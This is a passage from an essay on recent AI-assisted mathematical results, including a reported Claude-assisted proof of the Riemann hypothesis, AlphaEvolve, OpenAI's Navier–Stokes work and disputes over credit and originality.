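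Cheng's comparison works well for those who value the climb, but mathematicians also care about what a proof lets them learn. The proof settles thousands of published results that assumed the hypothesis. An explanation would be even more useful. Hector Pasten, a Chilean mathematician, said that a correct and understood proof would complete a partial dictionary between different branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

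Alpöge says that an ordinary-language version, which Claude helped draft, ran to more than 250,000 pages and was unreadable. Many outlets repeated the figure, but he later apologised for a joke about it, so the exact number may be unreliable. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has published a draft to help colleagues with the methods, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). As of December, no journal had published a complete human-readable account.

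thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used Claude to cut the code from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, while Datta credits a version of the same length to a team of mathematicians. At 40 lines a page, the shorter version would still fill 1,900 pages. But cutting more than 99% of the code suggests that most of the original wasn't essential to the argument, and it gives people a better chance of finding the main ideas.

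The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided by early December whether to award Alpöge its prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the proof "an announcement of historic significance" but said the rules came from "a pre-AI era". They require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Even if a readable paper appeared in 2027, the institute could not award the prize before 2029.

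The proof may contain a new concept. In March, before the proof, Terence Tao of UCLA, another Fields Medal winner, said mathematicians were "pretty sure" that a proof would require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. If he was right, the proof contains either a new connection, which would fit Boden's combinational creativity, or a new type of mathematics, which might count as transformational creativity.

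The best candidate for a new concept is the use of a chain of theta lifts in place of repeated zeros. It relates two things that mathematicians had treated separately, and the same method works for both the zeta function and Dirichlet L-functions. Because these functions are closely related, this is only modest evidence that the idea is reusable. The evidence would be stronger if mathematicians used the chain to solve a problem that Alpöge and Claude had not considered, though they will probably have to understand the proof first.

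### AlphaEvolve, Navier–Stokes and 722 manuscripts

The division of labour between people and AI is clearer in AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. People choose a problem and write a program that scores possible answers. Language models then propose changes to a candidate program, the scoring program tests the results, and the better versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method of this kind, from 1969.

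The machine supplied the key step here, and anyone can check it with algebra. The method can also be reused on larger tables by dividing them into blocks. It is less clear whether the method contains a new concept. Someone can follow the list of 48 multiplications without knowing why it works, and the list doesn't by itself explain how to find a better one for tables of another size.

The Navier–Stokes case is much more contentious. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move, and Clay offered another million dollars to anyone who could show whether a smooth flow can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had shown that a smooth flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The prize rules allow such a force, but many mathematicians would find a breakdown without one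 more interesting, because a breakdown is more surprising when nothing is stirring the fluid.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge, who was working in a personal capacity, had been studying the problem for a year with the help of Claude and OpenAI's Codex. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, they posted papers on related fluid equations. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) traces their approach to earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

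According to *anaguma's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, Buckmaster worried that OpenAI might have trained its model on their Codex sessions, which contained their drafts. He also alleged that the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

The second of our four questions therefore has no agreed answer. If the model had seen the drafts, the key idea might have come from Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had also used AI. Concern that the model was trained on the drafts isn't evidence that it was, but outsiders can't rule it out without access to OpenAI's records.

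*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) includes the forced breakdown among theorems that computers have checked. Yet researchers have less confidence in OpenAI's proof than in the Riemann proof, according to a BBC report summarised in Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*. Some also accuse OpenAI of relying on earlier work more than it acknowledged. Lean can't settle that complaint, because its kernel checks only whether a theorem follows from the axioms. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result of their own.

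In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. According to Xena, about 45% came with some Lean code, so people have to check the remaining 400 or so by reading them. OpenAI has retracted three of those because of a sign error. Readers had only had about five weeks to look for other errors, so three in 400, which would be an excellent record for human authors, may be an undercount. By mid-November, nobody had systematically run Buzzard's tests on the papers with Lean code.

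One of the papers, on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, may offer the best evidence that AI can produce a reusable concept. This hypothesis is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis and claims only that all the zeros lie at least some fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1. Tao called the result the "biggest advance on the subject in 50 years", according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). If this was the work that Alpöge recorded as the "Stepanov determinant", he and Claude used another AI system's idea to prove something stronger within six weeks. But OpenAI hadn't released the model, so outsiders couldn't check how much people had helped it.

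A huge collection of correct theorems could still contribute little to understanding. Seven experts on computer-checked proofs welcome AI's new ability in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), but warn against putting all of mathematics into Lean as fast as possible. They think doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. A library is useful when people can find a definition in it and build on it, which is difficult if thousands of files define nearly the same thing in slightly different ways.

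In biology, the dispute is about who supplied the key idea. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, The New York Times reported. An experiment can confirm a prediction about an enzyme, but it cannot show whether the prediction came from Claude or the group. To settle the dispute, someone would have to compare what the group told Claude with what Claude added.

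### Recombination under expert guidance

Sceptics can explain most of these results without granting machines much originality. On their view, a language model is trained on nearly all published mathematics and can combine methods that no single person knows, while an expert points it at the right problem and recognises a promising answer. The Riemann case seems to fit this view well. Stepanov's method dates from 1969, theta lifts were already established, and Alpöge says he guided the work to the right setting. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Sutherland also stresses that the proof builds on the work of many mathematicians.

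A dispute over an earlier result shows that the sources of a combination can be hard to find. According to TechSpot, Alpöge reported in the summer of 2026 that an Anthropic model had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, open for 87 years, with a counterexample. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a co-author of an unfinished manuscript that had been online since January 2025 without his knowledge. He believes AI models had ingested it after 18 months online, and he discusses how it relates to a seven-page AI paper, apparently on the same conjecture. He doesn't show that any model used the manuscript. But a search of published papers would have missed it, so an idea that looks new may simply come from an obscure source.

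The usual reply is that human mathematicians combine old ideas too. The Poincaré conjecture is the only Clay problem that people have solved without AI. Grigori Perelman's proof relied on a technique that Richard Hamilton had developed over two decades, and Perelman said Hamilton deserved as much credit as he did. Hardly anyone concludes that Perelman was unoriginal. Very little mathematics would count as original if we excluded combining known methods in a way that nobody had managed for 167 years.

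This is a good reply to the charge that AI only recombines old ideas. It also fits Rule and Piantadosi's argument that a learner can build useful concepts entirely out of old ones. Some of the stronger claims about the limits of language models now look very doubtful. For example, Longo thought they couldn't produce proofs by contradiction, but Alpöge's archive contains about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and it would be astonishing if Claude had proved none of them that way.

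The reply is weaker on guidance. Perelman chose his problem and knew when he had solved it, whereas Alpöge made many of the choices for Claude. Claude's failed attempt in the summer suggests that guidance mattered, though the model may have improved by November. We could learn more by giving the same version of Claude the same starting material without Alpöge, and by giving both to several other number theorists. If only Alpöge got a proof, he would deserve more of the credit than he claims in his note.

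A machine that needs an expert to choose its direction can't carry out Good's chain of improvements alone. But it may still form a concept, just as a detective can solve a case that her chief assigned to her. So the sceptics' reading and the claim that Claude formed a new concept could both be true.

### A selected sample

Companies announce the problems their systems solve but seldom list the failures. We know about Claude's failed attempt at the Riemann hypothesis mainly because it led to something else worth publishing. The 722 papers would be stronger evidence of the ability of OpenAI's model if it had tried 1,000 problems than if it had tried 100,000. DeepMind disclosed more about AlphaEvolve, reporting that on a set of more than 50 problems, the system matched the best known answer in about three-quarters and improved on it in about a fifth.

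One confirmed case is enough to show that a machine can do something, however that case was selected. But selection matters a great deal for predicting how often machines will succeed or how much each success will cost. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for Navier–Stokes, according to TechSpot. Selection also affects what we know about individual cases. Alpöge chose which moments to describe in his note and presumably left out most of Claude's unhelpful suggestions.

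The Riemann hypothesis is less open to this objection than the other results. People had singled it out in advance, so nobody can say that Anthropic picked an easy problem after the fact. Yudkowsky had called it the obvious "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI, and forecasters expected a proof much later. According to thezvi, Tao thought 35 days before the announcement that a proof needed something beyond current AI and might come in 2050. The problem may still turn out to be one that suited AI unusually well.

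Yudkowsky expects the same methods to work on anything people can definitely test, including the design of better AI. Understanding AI considers this possible, but suggests the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. The answer depends partly on how good the tests are. Lean can check a proof of 17 million lines within hours, and a single lemma much faster. Testing whether a new training method works on the largest models may take months and require paying for a full training run.
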